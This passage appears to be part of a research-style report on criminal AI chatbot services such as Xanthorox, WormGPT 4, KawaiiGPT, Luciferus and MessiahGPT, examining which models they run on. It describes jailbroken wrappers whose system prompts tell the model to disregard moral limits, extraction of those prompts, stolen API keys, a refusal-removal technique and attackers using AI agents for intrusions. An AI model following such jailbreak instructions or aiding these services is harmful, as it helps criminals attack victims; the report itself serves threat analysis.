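Privacy is especially hard for a buyer to check, and the chatbot Xanthorox promised it falsely. Its developer announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and began advertising it openly on criminal forums in February 2025, the same two months in which xzin0vich and keanu posted their adverts. Xanthorox cost $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with extra features. The developer said it ran custom-built models on its own servers and sent nothing to companies such as OpenAI or Google, and presented this as an advance on WormGPT and other tools that relied on jailbreaks.

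Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the Xanthorox chatbot for TrendAI and reported the results in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. The chatbot wrote clear, well-commented code for running a concealed malicious program and for disguising scripts. But it couldn't access the internet, although its interface had an option for this, and it had no information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that it fell short of its advertising.

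The researchers easily obtained the chatbot's system prompt, which instructed the model to disregard guidelines and moral limits. That would be an odd instruction for a custom model, since its developer could have left the guardrails out. When the researchers repeatedly asked which model it ran on, the chatbot named Gemini Pro, which Google offers only on its own infrastructure.

This is much the same kind of evidence as Cato had for Grok. Sancho and colleagues also inferred the version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from the amount of text the chatbot said it could handle at once. That inference is about as shaky as Cato's use of the Mixtral figures. But they also sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules. Cato's report contains no such confirmation from xAI or Mistral AI.

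Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, gave a fuller account. Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, which the developer had connected with open-source software. The chatbot had named a real backend but left out the others, and keanu-WormGPT's answer of "Grok" could be similarly incomplete. Customers who paid $300 a month for what was sold as a private, self-hosted service had been sending at least some of their requests to Google. Google disabled every account and project it had identified as part of the service.

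Sancho and colleagues suspect that the dependence on Google also explains why the chatbot had no internet access. Google could have noticed the chatbot visiting malicious websites, so the developer had a reason to block browsing. A seller with no outside provider would not face that risk.

### Stolen API keys

Closing an operator's account may not end a service, because the operator can buy other people's API keys on the black market. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers exploit weaknesses in open-source AI tools to steal and resell the keys stored there. The victims pay for the buyers' usage. Sophos saw one forum seller offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

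Cato does not say whose key keanu used. If keanu had bought a stolen one, tracing it would have led xAI to a legitimate customer. Cancelling the key would still have interrupted the service, but only until keanu bought another.

Some dishonest resellers steal from their customers as well as swapping one model for another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the customers' own Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

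### Custom and uncensored models

Unit 42 sees more originality in the market, arguing that some malicious models are more than jailbroken versions of public ones. It classifies WormGPT 4 and another chatbot, KawaiiGPT, as purpose-built, meaning that someone made or adapted a model specifically for attacks.

WormGPT 4 went on sale around 27 September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, with an option to get the full source code. Its developers neither confirm nor deny that they trained or fine-tuned a model. KawaiiGPT is free on GitHub, and its creator says it is a custom model. Unit 42 leaves open whether this is true.

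In Unit 42's tests, WormGPT 4 wrote a ransom note and a script that would encrypt a victim's files. KawaiiGPT wrote a phishing email and basic scripts for spreading through a network and stealing emails. These outputs don't help identify the backend models, since a jailbroken commercial model might have written the same things.

Some details in Unit 42's article suggest that KawaiiGPT may itself be a wrapper. The researchers often had it running in under five minutes, which would be quick for software that included a large model. In an update shown in a screenshot, the creator also mentions operating expenses and developments involving "Grok / Claude". A custom model on the creator's own server could explain the quick set-up and the expenses, but the mention of Grok and Claude fits a wrapper better.

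Google Threat Intelligence Group says that criminals struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones instead. It gives only one detailed example, Xanthorox, but as Gemini's provider, Google could examine how that service used the model. Unit 42, by contrast, had only the behaviour of the two chatbots it studied and their makers' statements as evidence. The label "purpose-built" is best treated as unproven for both chatbots.

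Sellers who use uncensored models don't have to jailbreak a model or train their own. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin and colleagues, identifies 11,598 such models, but sellers have fewer useful options than that. About three quarters are compressed copies of other models, and the descriptions of only 413 indicate a use in offensive cybersecurity. The supply is easy to expand, though. One technique that requires few resources removes a finished model's ability to refuse, and in the researchers' tests it raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from about 13 to 68 percent.

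The study also found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Most offered erotic role-play, but ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Six of the applications used an uncensored version of Mixtral, which was among the most common backends. Such models are easy to rename. Muah.AI, a role-play service, presented two open-weight models to its users as "LLMv1" and "LLMv2".

Some forum users skip the seller. Lin and colleagues found 32 underground posts about uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to run a model at home as an alternative to services such as WormGPT. Running a model at home also provides the privacy that Xanthorox only promised. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that developers can't monitor what people ask a model that runs on their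 own computer.

Sancho and colleagues think sellers still jailbreak commercial models because the models people can host themselves don't yet match what the big providers offer. A seller therefore has to choose between a stronger model that its provider can cut off and a weaker one that nobody can take away.

### Services on sale in 2026

Sellers were still making both choices in 2026. The closest parallel to keanu-WormGPT is Kriminal.ai, the other chatbot that researchers traced to Grok. Its site advertised unfiltered answers, listed five price tiers and took payment in cryptocurrency. According to Todd, researchers at the security company ThreatDown relied on the site's production code, and the chatbot's own answers pointed to the same model. Because of the code, the evidence that Kriminal.ai used Grok is stronger than Cato's evidence for keanu-WormGPT.

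Luciferus was probably built on an open-weight model. Its seller advertised it on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026 and claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify this claim. Sophos researchers believe, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, the cheapest version supplied source code, but Sophos did not run it. The forum advert listed subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website listed them at $22 to about $47.

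The operator of MessiahGPT claims to have built its model from scratch, using material such as dark web archives and leaked documents, according to Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools*. Ticong (2026) reports in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* that the security company Trellix found the service on sale to criminals. Antipov (2026) gives the price as $8 a month in *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys"). Researchers found the service online but couldn't verify its architecture, training data or performance. Training a competitive model from scratch is so expensive that an $8 subscription makes the operator's claim hard to believe, though the price doesn't show what the service runs on.

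Buyers can try some of the newer products before paying. Red Sky Alliance reports that MessiahGPT offers a trial and that DarkGPT, a name already in use in 2023, gives new users three free queries. Customers can judge the answers in a trial, but they are unlikely to learn where the answers come from. Even Trellix could not determine whether the new DarkGPT was a modified local model or a wrapper.

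### What the chatbots add

Capable criminals probably gain little from these products, because they can use leading models directly. Anthropic's September report covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. After breaking into a software company, one of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, a single French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and related organisations, using only stolen API keys.

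These attackers used Claude to carry out large parts of an intrusion, far more than the phishing email and single script that Cato requested. The cases show that a criminal can get a lot of help from a leading model without paying for a WormGPT. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often criminals succeed this way.

Guardrails haven't been much of an obstacle either. In August 2026 Cisco Talos described attackers getting help from AI models without sophisticated tricks. When a model refused one attacker, the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. If this is common, a seller's ready-made jailbreak saves a skilled customer little effort.

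Beginners may have more to gain. Unit 42 argues that criminal chatbots let people with few skills attempt attacks that used to require expertise. This is plausible, but security researchers ran its tests, and they know what to ask for and can recognise a bad answer. A fair test would compare beginners using a criminal chatbot with beginners using an ordinary model or a free uncensored one.

Some cybercriminals want help using AI. Sophos found forum users asking one another how to set up AI tools, and since January 2026 it has seen more offers to hire or team up with specialists who can put AI to criminal use. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) found growing curiosity about AI in more than 160 conversations on cybercrime forums. But Sophos notes that sellers use AI claims as marketing, and that some forum members dismiss the technology and tell others to rely on their own skills.
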